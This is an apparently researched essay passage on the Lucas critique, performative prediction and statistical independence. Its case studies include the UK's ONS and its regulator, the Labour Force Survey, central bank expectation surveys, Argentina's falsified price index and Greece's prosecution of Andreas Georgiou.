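When inflation exceeds what people expect, output rises above normal, say by 1% for each percentage point of the excess. While people expect a steady 2%, the data show a reliable link between output and inflation itself, and a year of 5% inflation comes with output 3% above normal. A government that tried to make this gain permanent by holding inflation at 5% would lose it as soon as people came to expect 5%.

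Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. A temporary tax credit for investment, unlike a permanent one, gives firms a reason to buy machines now rather than later. Economists had estimated the effect of the American credit by assuming that firms thought it was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that was on for an average of one year and off for an average of five, and found that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as that method implied. He assumed that firms adjust within a year, and thought that slower adjustment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller.

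Lucas didn't deny that the big models forecast well. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors, which lets a model follow slow changes in behaviour from one quarter to the next. But forecasting well this way doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of an untried policy, and these adjustments don't prepare it for a sudden change, such as a tax rise that the government announces as temporary.

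### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two better-known sayings are easy to confuse with the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to British policies that relied on a past relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. If a central bank limits one kind of deposit because the amount held used to move with spending, commercial banks can offer a similar account that falls outside the definition, so spending continues but the statistic no longer tracks it.

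In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on evaluating social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A school that the authorities judge by its test scores may teach little except the test, which makes the scores misleading and the teaching worse.

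Under Goodhart's law, a relationship used for control tends to fail, whatever the reason. Campbell's law is about people with a stake in the number. The Lucas critique gives a specific reason for failure: people's decisions depend on what they believe about policy. It applies even when nobody targets a statistic or tries to game one. The households that went from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, were just forecasting sensibly.

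### When good policy hides a relationship

A relationship can also disappear from the data while the mechanism behind it keeps working. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2019) uses this to explain why the Phillips curve had become so hard to find.

Suppose each point of output above normal adds one point of inflation, and the bank dislikes deviations of output and inflation equally. If an oil shock adds 2 points to inflation, the bank's best response is to push output 1 point below normal, which leaves inflation 1 point above target. After an equally large fall in oil prices, it lets output rise 1 point above normal, and inflation ends up 1 point below target. In the data, high inflation goes with low output, the opposite of the true relationship.

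If the disturbance is instead a change in demand, such as a spending boom, the bank can offset it completely. Output and inflation then stay where they were, so the episode does not show up in the data. If the bank also makes a few mistakes, these move output and inflation in the same direction, which can cancel out the opposite pattern created by other disturbances and leave no correlation.

Milton Friedman compared this to a thermostat. The thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel on cold days to keep the house at 20 degrees, so fuel use and indoor temperature are uncorrelated. If the owner concluded that the boiler had no effect and switched it off, the house would get cold. Similarly, a central bank that saw no Phillips curve in its data and stopped responding to booms could make the curve reappear.

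The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a boom in a single city. McLeay and Tenreyro therefore compared American metropolitan areas, where policy couldn't mask the relationship, and found a steeper Phillips curve than in national data. This shows that the weak national correlation is poor evidence that the curve flattened, though it doesn't prove that the curve never did.

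### How large is the effect in practice?

Several studies found that the Fed's response to inflation changed over the post-war decades, yet simple equations that leave out expectations often seemed to stay stable, apparently contrary to the Lucas critique. To find out why, Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the Fed's policy rule shifts as much as other researchers had estimated, so that the critique holds by construction. When he fitted an ordinary backward-looking model to the simulated data, its coefficients were remarkably stable, which he explained by the modest size of the policy shifts and the weak link between policy and the coefficients.

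A formula in the 2002 working paper of the same title shows how much depends on how far people look ahead. It gives the coefficient that links this period's output gap, the distance of output from normal, to last period's. Under the weak rule, the Fed raises its rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and 0.5 for each point of output gap. Under the strong rule, it raises the rate by 2.5 and 1.0 points. Rudebusch regards changes of this size as roughly what happened in the United States. His parameter values give these results:

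| How forward-looking people are | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slightly | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Moderately | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Extremely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

He considers the middle two rows realistic. The shifts there are much smaller than the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in the opening example, and a test could easily miss them in a few decades of noisy data. But a shift that is hard to detect can still be important. If we ignore the other terms in the equation, an output gap of 1 point shrinks to about 0.34 after eight periods with a coefficient of 0.87, and to about 0.16 with one of 0.79.

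In other simulations, Jesper Lindé did find significant shifts, though Rudebusch objects that Lindé's artificial economy matched the real one poorly. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) starts from an economy in which the central bank at first responds too weakly to inflation, so inflation can follow more than one path. When the bank becomes stricter, both the coefficients and the size of the random errors change. The critique matters once the tests allow for the change in the errors. Results that seem to show stability may therefore be partly due to tests that assumed constant errors.

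More recent evidence suggests that a change of policy alters people's beliefs about future policy more than it alters the relationship between unemployment and inflation. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2022) uses price data for American states going back to 1978. It finds that the curve was already very flat in the early 1980s and has flattened only modestly since. It attributes most of the sharp fall in inflation at that time to changed beliefs about long-run monetary policy. An economist who fitted a national equation to those years without accounting for beliefs would have attributed the fall to unemployment, and then expected later recessions to lower inflation far more than they did.

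In experiments by Weber and colleagues, messages about inflation lost most of their effect between 2018 and early 2022, which shows that belief coefficients can change within a few years. That change followed a rise in inflation, not a new policy rule, so it doesn't directly test Lucas's argument. Old equations are probably adequate for policy changes similar in size to those already in the data. A central bank most wants a forecast when it is about to do something new, but the equations deserve much less trust then.

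### Remedies and their weaknesses

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions explicitly. In the Phillips curve example, an economist would estimate b and R separately, work out what G would be under the new policy, and calculate the new slope. Bernanke and Woodford also advised central banks to rely on such structural models. However, calling a model structural doesn't guarantee that its parameters are fixed. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003) develops tests of whether they are, and reports that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit better. Faust (2005), in *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?*, judged all existing models "grossly deficient relative to the ideal" and saw no prospect of correcting this in the medium term.

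Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports an argument that Lucas's strategy is itself open to the Lucas critique. Roughly, if people are as forward-looking as the theory requires, they already expect that the government may change its policy some day, and they behave accordingly. A model that assumes they expected the old rule to last forever therefore gets their past behaviour wrong.

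Announcing the new rule in advance makes people's reactions easier to predict. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". But most households don't hear central bank announcements, and some who do won't believe them. If 40% of people adopt the new coefficient of 0.2 and the rest keep 0.8, the average is 0.56, and after 5% inflation people on average expect 2.8%. The old equation would predict 4%, and the theory of the new rule would predict 1%. The bank could estimate the share of believers from surveys, though that share will change as people see whether the bank follows the rule.

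A small trial avoids some of this guesswork. A statistical office can test a new question on part of its sample. A central bank can try out a message on randomly chosen households, but it can't try out a stricter interest-rate policy on one town. Even where a trial is possible, people may respond differently because they know it will end. In Lucas's calculation, a temporary tax credit had several times the effect of a permanent one, so a one-year trial would have greatly overstated the effect of a permanent scheme. A trial on a few people also doesn't change what everyone else expects.

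The bank can also adopt the new policy and watch for breaks in its equations. It will quickly notice a break as large as the one in the opening example, but smaller breaks take longer. Suppose quarterly forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the new policy shifts them by half a point on average. It takes about 16 quarters for the average error to be twice its standard error, and by then the bank has set rates with the wrong equation for four years.

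Finding a break also doesn't identify its cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes drift that comes from outside, such as an ageing population, from drift caused by using a model. The two can be hard to tell apart when, for example, a pandemic and a new policy rule arrive in the same year. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and none of the other remedies is reliable enough to use alone.

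### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general framework for predictions that alter their own data. Again, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that its use brings about. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a piece of data Z, the quantity of interest is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

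The model appears twice, because it determines both the predictions and the data that test them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself. In symbols, θ* is stable if, among all values of θ,

θ* minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ*).

In this second definition, the data stay the same while θ varies. Retraining a stable model on fresh data produces the same model.

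The usual response to changing data is to retrain again and again, each time on the data that the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move when θ changes by one unit. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For a model that predicts one number and is trained on squared error, γ / β is 1, so retraining converges if a one-point change in the prediction moves the outcome by less than a point.

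If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road jams. If predicting a clear road always causes a jam and predicting a jam always keeps the road clear, the retrained app alternates between the two predictions forever. A central bank that strictly targets private forecasts has the same problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that nobody in the traffic example is gaming a measure, so performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law.

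Even when retraining does converge, it can converge to a bad model. Suppose a lender predicts one default rate, θ, for a group of similar borrowers, and charges them more the higher it is. The actual default rate is 0.2 + 0.6θ. The sensitivity is 0.6, so the condition holds. A lender who starts with a prediction of 20% sees 32% default, retrains, then sees 39%, then 44%, and ends up at 50%. The expected squared error for each borrower is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which gives this table:

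| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The stable model predicts the default rate exactly but has the highest error of any model. Half of the borrowers default, so each outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Retraining would never reveal this, because the default rate in every new batch of data matches the predicted 50%.

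The optimal model isn't necessarily a good one either. Predictions of 0% and 100% both have the lowest possible error, but one leaves a fifth of the borrowers in default and the other leaves four-fifths in default. Prediction error doesn't measure what happens to the borrowers, so someone has to decide separately which outcome is better.

The lender's influence in this example is strong. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε. If the influence were weaker, with an actual rate of 0.2 + 0.1θ, the stable prediction would be 22% and the optimal one 19%, and retraining would do little harm.

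Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a modeller can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to show that it is optimal she has to know what data every other model would produce. This is the Lucas critique again, since data collected under one model don't show what would happen under another. The framework also usually assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same data. That assumption is doubtful for inflation expectations, because people who have lived through high inflation may react differently afterwards. It is also doubtful for an AI system whose developer retrains it on values the system has already influenced.

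Accuracy is therefore a weak safeguard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that rewarding forecasters for accuracy can even make things worse. Suppose the chance of high inflation is 70%, and a published forecast moves it halfway towards the forecast. A forecaster who honestly says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. If she says 100%, her expected error falls to 0.15, because her forecast raises the chance of high inflation to 85%.

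Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed amount regardless of the outcome, and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported what they believed. The auditor then needs an independent idea of what an honest forecast would have been, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one.

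## Separating those who produce statistics from those who regulate and use them

Chan's proposal needs an auditor who can judge a forecast that someone else made. Official statistics need a similar auditor, because hardly anyone can check an unemployment rate for themselves. The statistics also need some protection from the people who use, fund and announce them.

If a labour ministry runs the unemployment survey, certifies its own methods, designs job schemes, sets the survey's budget and decides when to publish, it could mislead the public without falsifying anything. It could keep a flattering definition of unemployment, underfund a survey that produces unwelcome results or publish bad figures on a busy news day. The table shows what can go wrong when the producer of a figure, or whoever controls the producer, also does one of the other jobs.

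| Job | What can go wrong | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the producer | Weak methods get approved | A separate regulator or outside reviewers |
| Using the figure in policy | Officials prefer methods that make their policy look good | The head of the statistical office chooses the methods |
| Funding the work | A survey with unwelcome results loses its money | Budgets set for several years, and public reasons for cuts |
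| Announcing the result | Ministers delay bad news or present it as good news | A fixed release calendar and a separate statistical release |

Funding is the hardest job to separate, because governments pay for official statistics. *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority by Professor Denise Lievesley CBE* (2024) reports that Britain's Coronavirus Infection Survey stopped in 2023 after the health security agency withdrew its money. A smaller survey later replaced it. The agency may just have wanted to save money, but outsiders can't easily tell that from a cut made to avoid unwelcome results. Lievesley wanted the board that oversees British statistics to object at the highest levels of government in such cases, even when it doesn't fund the survey.

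Too much separation can also do harm, because a producer that rarely talks to users won't know what they need. Many users told Lievesley that they couldn't see how the statistical agenda was set. She proposed a national assembly of users and producers every three years, and the first took place in 2025.

### Release dates, early access and political comment

A statistical office with a fixed calendar announces the date and time of each release well in advance. A government then can't hold back a bad figure until after an election without people noticing that it's late.

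Pre-release access means giving ministers and their advisers the figures before the public gets them. Its defenders argue that a minister should be ready to answer questions when a figure comes out. But she can also use the time to prepare a distraction or, if staff are still writing the commentary, press them to soften it. Anyone who sees a market-moving figure early can also leak it or trade on it.

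The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended pre-release access to its own figures in July 2017, except in rare cases such as the pandemic. Other British departments still allow it, and Scottish ministers can see some statistics up to five days early. Lievesley recommended ending the practice across government.

In the United States, the president can see the main economic figures early, usually the evening before publication. On the morning of 1 June 2018, about an hour before the monthly jobs report, Donald Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. Bond yields rose because traders guessed correctly that the report was good. The tweet contained no figures, which shows how hard it is to give someone early access without the information spreading.

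Rules on when officials may comment on new statistics are meant to let the technical explanation come first. Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which the White House budget office issued in 1985, required other executive branch officials to wait an hour after a release before commenting in public. The statistical agency's staff could explain the data during that hour. The European approach is to keep the statistical release separate from any political statement, without a set delay. A delay gives journalists time to read the release before officials comment on it, but an hour is of little use if the president has hinted at the result before the release.

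### Four sets of rules

The main legal texts agree that professional statisticians should choose the methods. They differ much more on who checks the statisticians and who can see the results early.

| Text | Who chooses the methods | Who checks the producer | Early access for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Fundamental Principles | Statistical agencies, on professional grounds | No specific body | No specific rule |
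| European Statistics Code of Practice (2017) | The head of the statistical office | Visiting reviewers and a European advisory board | Allowed if limited, justified, controlled and public |
| UK Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 | The ONS, for its own figures | A regulator under the same board as the ONS | Ministers write the rules |
| US directives and the 2024 rule | The statistical agency | The White House budget office | Allowed for the president and senior advisers |

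The UN principles are the broadest. They are also the weakest, because a country that ignores them faces no penalty. The European code is more detailed, and a separate EU regulation makes professional independence a legal duty.

The British act lets the statistics board write a code of practice for official statistics, but it leaves the rules on pre-release access to ministers. Ministers who benefit from early access therefore decide how much they get, which probably helps explain why departments kept the practice after the ONS ended it for its own statistics.

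Most American statistical agencies belong to the departments whose policies their figures help people judge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, is part of the Department of Labor. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued a rule that turned four duties from an earlier directive into a regulation: to produce relevant and timely information, to be accurate, to be objective, and to keep respondents' answers confidential. The rule also required departments to let their agencies decide what to publish and when, without asking for approval.

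This protects an agency from its own department, but much less from the White House. The budget office writes the rules, oversees the agencies and prepares the president's budget, so one political office both regulates the agencies and proposes their funding. An administration can also revise the directives without a vote in Congress.

### One board for the producer and the regulator

Britain has a regulator whose only job is to set and enforce standards for official statistics, an arrangement Lievesley describes as unique. The UK Statistics Authority has two arms. The ONS produces statistics, and the Office for Statistics Regulation assesses statistics from the ONS and other parts of government. Both answer to the Authority's board.

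The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statement on OSR’s separation from ONS* describes how the regulator stays separate from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The regulator reports to a committee of four non-executive members of the UK Statistics Authority's board and the regulator's head. No ONS employee sits on the committee. It reviews the regulator's budget before the board approves it, and ONS executives have no say in that budget. The head of the regulator reports to the Authority's chair, gives evidence to Parliament and issues press statements without ONS approval.

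People who worked within this structure told Lievesley that it worked well, though some admitted it looked odd on paper. People further away worried that the two arms were too cosy. She examined the arrangement, sat in on a meeting of the regulation committee and found no tangible evidence that they were. The chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the Authority also considered the separation sufficient.

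With a single board, the people who hear the regulator's warnings can also tell the ONS to act, whereas a regulator outside the Authority might have to rely on publicity. But a board responsible for the ONS's reputation may not want to hear how bad things are, and it is awkward for the regulator to criticise the board that approves its budget.

Lievesley's evidence answers only part of this objection. She looked for signs that the regulator was soft on the ONS, but a strict regulator could still achieve little if the board didn't follow up its findings. Her review contained a warning about this, since some board members thought the papers they received didn't present problems frankly and could hide how serious they were.

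### What went wrong with the Labour Force Survey

Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the ONS interviews people about their work. Fewer and fewer people agreed to take part, and in October 2023 the ONS suspended the survey's estimates because of concerns about quality, as Brearley reports in *Treasury Committee takes aim at ONS on labour force data*. The chair of the Treasury Committee later warned the UK Statistics Authority that unreliable labour data were making it harder for the country to set monetary and fiscal policy.

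Low response is a problem mainly when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 people in the labour force have jobs and 50 don't, so the unemployment rate is 5%. If a fifth of each group answers, the survey counts 190 people with jobs and 10 without, and the estimate is also 5%. If the share of unemployed people who answer rises to 24%, the survey counts 12 of them, and the estimate rises to 5.9% although nobody has lost a job. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men, but this doesn't help if unemployed young men are more willing to answer than employed ones.

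ONS researchers looked for this kind of bias by linking survey answers to tax records, which show who is on a payroll. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes this as early work, not yet ready for use in official figures. Payroll records also leave out the self-employed and don't show whether someone without a job is looking for one.

The survey has partly recovered. News Anyway's *UK unemployment rate falls to 4.6% as vacancies drop 22,000 to 690,000* (2026) puts the survey's sample at about 80,000 people for July to September. The unemployment rate fell by 0.3 percentage points that quarter, partly because the group of households leaving the survey had unusually high unemployment. The Bank of England has to work out how much of such a fall is real before it sets interest rates.

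The ONS has also continued to make mistakes. In May and early June 2026, it assigned interviewers to the wrong survey. It expected to lose about 1,200 household interviews, or 19%, according to LBC's *ONS admits fresh error impacting upcoming jobs data* (2026). The ONS later judged the effect on its headline figures to be minimal.

The long-term solution is to replace the old survey with the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people mostly fill in online. In a letter to the Treasury Committee's chair, the UK Statistics Authority describes a new core version that takes about 15 minutes per household instead of 30 and starts with 90,000 households each quarter. The ONS launched this version in July 2025, almost two years after it suspended the old survey's estimates.

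### Did the regulator find the faults in time?

The regulator had criticised the ONS for being defensive. In 2025 it also published a review of ONS economic statistics that warned of a growing risk to the quality of survey data, as Uhlig reports in *ONS urged to improve quality of survey data amid 'widespread concern'*. But the review came well over a year after the suspension, when the Bank of England and the Treasury already knew that the labour figures were unreliable.

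It is less clear what the regulator knew before October 2023. According to Beyond the Vote, a website with unofficial summaries of parliamentary evidence, the regulator had raised problems through the board's regulation committee, but nobody checked properly whether the ONS had fixed them. Another summary on the site dates the first recognition of falling response rates to March 2020 and the first concern in the board's minutes to September 2023. These summaries aren't transcripts, so the dates need checking against the original evidence.

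They do fit what the MPs concluded after their inquiry. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) criticises the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office, the government department responsible for the Authority, for failing to act properly when problems emerged. The board could hear the regulator's warnings and direct the ONS, which is the main argument for having a single board, but it didn't act in time.

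The regulator had little power to make the ONS fix problems. It can publish criticism, make recommendations and refuse or suspend accreditation, a label for statistics that meet its code. It can't order the ONS to hire interviewers or move money between projects. It is also small, with a team of around 50 according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, while the ONS employs over 5,000 people.

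Losing accreditation embarrasses a statistical office and warns users, but it puts pressure only on an office that wants to regain it. In August 2026 the ONS told the regulator that it wouldn't seek reaccreditation for the Labour Force Survey and would concentrate on getting the survey's replacement accredited, according to ABC Money's *13.9% of UK households have nobody in work, ONS figures show* (2026). That is probably a sensible use of money, but it leaves Britain's main source of unemployment figures unaccredited until the replacement is ready, and the regulator can do little about it.

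Lievesley proposed that the ONS give the board an annual public account of how it had responded to each of the regulator's recommendations. A stronger version would set a deadline for every serious recommendation and require the board to explain publicly why it had let any deadline pass. Neither version requires a new law, and either would have made it harder to ignore falling response rates for years.

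### What the reviews recommended and what has changed

Three reviews in three years identified different causes of the problem. Sir Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, led the second for the Authority and the Cabinet Office. The BBC's *UK's data agency has 'deep seated' issues, review finds* quotes his conclusion that most of the well-known problems were "the consequence of ONS's own performance". He blamed choices senior leaders made over several years, an interest in new projects at the expense of core statistics, and senior managers' reluctance to hear bad news.

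| Review | Diagnosis | Proposal on structure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lievesley, 2024 | Producer and regulator are separate enough in practice | Keep one board and make the separation clearer in law | The government agreed in principle but gave it no priority |
| Devereux, 2025 | ONS leaders planned, budgeted and managed risk badly | Separate the top statistical job from running the ONS, and reconsider governance | The ONS got a separate chief executive in August 2025 |
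| MPs' committee, 2026 | The board and the Cabinet Office failed to act | Look again at the leadership structure | The government and the Authority promised to do so |

The biggest change so far has been to split the top job at the ONS. One person used to be both National Statistician, the country's chief adviser on statistics, and permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs the ONS. Research Live's *Operational and governance reforms needed at ONS, says review* explains that Devereux wanted to separate the roles for a time so that someone with experience of running a large operation could become permanent secretary. This makes sense, since most of the failures he found were in management.

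The split also creates a new risk, because a National Statistician who doesn't run the ONS can recommend a larger sample but doesn't control the money for it. Nobody held the statistical post after December 2025, and the Office for Statistics Regulation reported in its *State of the Statistical System 2026* that this had left the system without a single, visible leader. The government appointed André Loranger, the chief statistician of Canada, to the post in September 2026. The UK Statistics Authority's *André Loranger appointed as the UK’s next National Statistician* leaves open whether the two jobs will stay separate.

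The regulator credits the ONS with being more open about its problems and with prioritising the most important statistics instead of trying to maintain them all. The Authority accepted the MPs' findings in full in November 2026, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). But when Loranger was appointed, the two arms still shared a board, which still had an interim chair.

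Giving the regulator its own board, answerable to Parliament, would let it criticise the Authority's leaders without depending on them for its budget. The case for this is stronger now than when Lievesley rejected it, because the committee has found the Authority's board at fault. However, a separate board wouldn't by itself give the regulator power over ONS spending, and it would cut the regulator's direct link to the people who have that power. The change would be worthwhile only if someone also had a duty to respond to the regulator's findings.

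### When a central bank produces the figures it uses

The Bank of England depended on the ONS for labour figures and couldn't repair the ONS's survey. But central banks produce many other statistics themselves. The Fed publishes weekly figures on bank lending and deposits, and the ECB compiles the euro area's money supply and bank interest rates. This is practical because commercial banks already report to the central bank, which understands their accounts and has legal powers to demand data. A second institution would have to ask them for the same confidential information.

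The conflict of interest is usually small for such figures, since nobody judges the Fed by the volume of car loans. It grows when a central bank promises to control a figure it also compiles. Germany's Bundesbank, for instance, set public targets for money growth from the 1970s to the 1990s and produced the money statistics itself. Inflation targets mostly avoid this conflict, because statistical agencies such as the EU's Eurostat compile the price indices.

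Expectations surveys are a harder case, because central bankers cite stable expectations as evidence of their credibility. The New York Fed and the ECB still run their own surveys, which gives them far more freedom than buying a few questions in someone else's.

As Morris and Shin's model showed, a central bank's own survey is most useful to it before traders have seen the results. But statistical offices follow the principle that everyone should get the figures at the same time. A central bank can reasonably look at its survey before an interest-rate decision, but it should publish the results on a fixed date, whatever they are. Otherwise it could hold back results that make its decision look bad.

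The main risk is that the bank chooses how to measure its own success. Gorodnichenko and Coibion showed that the New York Fed's methods lower its survey figure, but there is no evidence that it chose them for that reason. The survey dates from 2013, when the Fed was more worried about inflation being too low, so lowering the results would not have made it look more successful. After 2021 a lower figure did suit the Fed, but by then changing the method in either direction would have looked suspicious.

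Hiring a polling company doesn't remove this risk. The ECB uses one for its interviews, and the Bank of England commissions one to ask the public about inflation, but each bank still chooses the questions and the headline figure. Contracting out the interviews may make respondents think less about the central bank behind the survey, though that depends on whether the interviewer names it.

A university has less of a stake in whether expectations look anchored, but it needs money to run a survey. For years, the University of Michigan let Thomson Reuters, a financial news company, distribute its consumer survey. Paying clients got the results five minutes before the public, and some high-speed traders got them two seconds before other clients. Thomson Reuters stopped the two-second service in 2013, during an investigation by New York's attorney general. Commercial surveys depend even more on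 selling their results, and their owners may have less reason to publish individual answers that outsiders can check.

A central bank that runs its own survey can reduce the risk by letting outside statisticians approve the headline measure and any later change to it, and by releasing anonymous individual answers promptly. It also helps if another organization keeps running a survey with different methods and funders. Without Michigan's higher figures, researchers would have had less reason to question the New York Fed's design.

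## Protecting independence when a government dislikes the numbers

Rules that separate a statistical office from the people who use its figures matter most when those people want different figures. In Argentina, the government took over the national statistical office and published false inflation rates for years. In Greece, courts convicted the chief statistician over figures that the EU had accepted. In the United States, the president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over a report that nobody has shown to be wrong.

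| | Argentina, 2007–2015 | Greece, from 2010 | United States, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities did | Fired the staff behind the price index and published false figures | Prosecuted the chief statistician after he corrected the deficit | Dismissed the head of the bureau |
| Safeguard that failed | Professional control of the index | The chief's sole responsibility for the figures | A four-year term of office |
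| Who noticed | Private economists, provinces and an academic with online prices | Eurostat and statisticians' associations | Everyone, because the president announced it |
| What repaired it | A change of government | A European court, then Greece's own Supreme Court | A successor from inside the bureau, though staff and money are still short |

### Argentina's price index

Argentina's inflation rose above 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the statistical office, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government had tried before the takeover to identify the shops in the index's sample, apparently so that it could press only those shops to hold prices down.

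During 2007, official inflation stayed below 9.7%, but by the end of the year people surveyed expected 30%. Private economists tracked small baskets of goods and found much higher inflation than the official rate. The government replied that their samples were too small to be representative.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, answered that objection with prices from supermarket websites. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded the price of every product for sale at one supermarket in each of five countries, including Argentina. Cavallo averaged the price changes, using official category weights in most countries, and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

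In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.0% in online prices and 3.2% in the official figures. In Venezuela, the rates were 27.4% and 29.4%. The online and official indexes also followed the same trend in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, however, the online rate was 20.1% and the official rate was 8.4%. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

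Cavallo then tested other explanations for the gap. He repeated the exercise with a small online shop for richer customers, in case the supermarket was unusual. He built an index from the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point, in case INDEC was sampling only controlled goods. He also rebuilt the official basket of basic foods with 45 carefully matched goods. Inflation came out far above the official rate each time. The price of the food basket rose by 91%, compared with 31% in the official version.

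The official figures also looked odd. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, online food prices jumped, but the official food basket hardly reacted. An index that took a third of each day's online inflation matched the official one closely. There is strong evidence that officials altered the figures, but how they did it is a guess. Cavallo suspects that they changed the totals at the end of the process, which only a handful of people see, instead of altering thousands of prices.

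The false prices also distorted other statistics. INDEC's poverty rate depends on the cost of a basic basket. The official rate was 9.9%, but Cavallo calculated 25.9% after correcting that cost.

The government targeted people who published other numbers. In February 2011 several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail. Seven provinces, which depend on federal money, said they would stop publishing their own estimates. Cavallo, who had been publishing daily figures since March 2008, was harder to stop because he could collect prices from abroad. Exposure didn't end the falsification. The IMF formally censured Argentina in 2013, but the repair came only after a new government took office in December 2015, withdrew the old index and started another. The independent index continued until February 2018, according to Inflación Verdadera, the website that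 published it.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece's official statistics became more accurate, but the statistician responsible suffered for it. European lenders demanded accurate accounts after the debt crisis began in late 2009. In August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, became head of ELSTAT, the country's new statistical authority. That November he sent Eurostat corrected figures, which raised the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of GDP, as EUobserver reported. Eurostat has accepted Greece's fiscal data without reservations since then, according to Euro2day's *Eurostat*.

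A criminal investigation of Georgiou began in September 2011. According to The Economist's *Significant figure*, one charge was that he had inflated the deficit and forced Greece to seek a bailout, causing an alleged €171 billion in damages. Courts cleared him three times, because higher courts annulled the first two acquittals, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). He also lost a case for "simple slander", an offence that can apply even to true statements if they damage someone's reputation. In May 2023, the Supreme Court annulled a ruling against him in that case (Amstat News, 2023).

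Georgiou was eventually convicted of breach of duty because he hadn't let ELSTAT's board vote on the figures before he sent them. A court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeals court retried him in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. A board can check a careless or biased chief, but a vote on the size of a deficit invites members to pick the answer they would like. The European code of practice therefore gives the head of the office "the sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases, as quoted in Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* (2023). Georgiou's work was still checked, because Eurostat reviewed his figures.

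The code was clear, but it couldn't protect him while Greek courts read it differently. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his trial had been unfair, because the Greek courts hadn't acted on his request to ask the EU's own court what the code meant. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a deputy prosecutor accepted that the Greek court had misinterpreted the code. The Supreme Court has since annulled the conviction (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*, 2026). The Greek newspaper article *Ο εφιάλτης* (2026) dates the ruling to about August 2026, almost sixteen years after he sent the figures.

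Xafa, a former IMF official who supports Georgiou, blames politicians in both parties that governed during those years. She says it suited them to say that inflated statistics had caused the austerity. Greek governments said they couldn't comment on cases before the courts. Whatever the motives, any Greek statistician who found an error during those years could see that correcting it might lead to prosecution.

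### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

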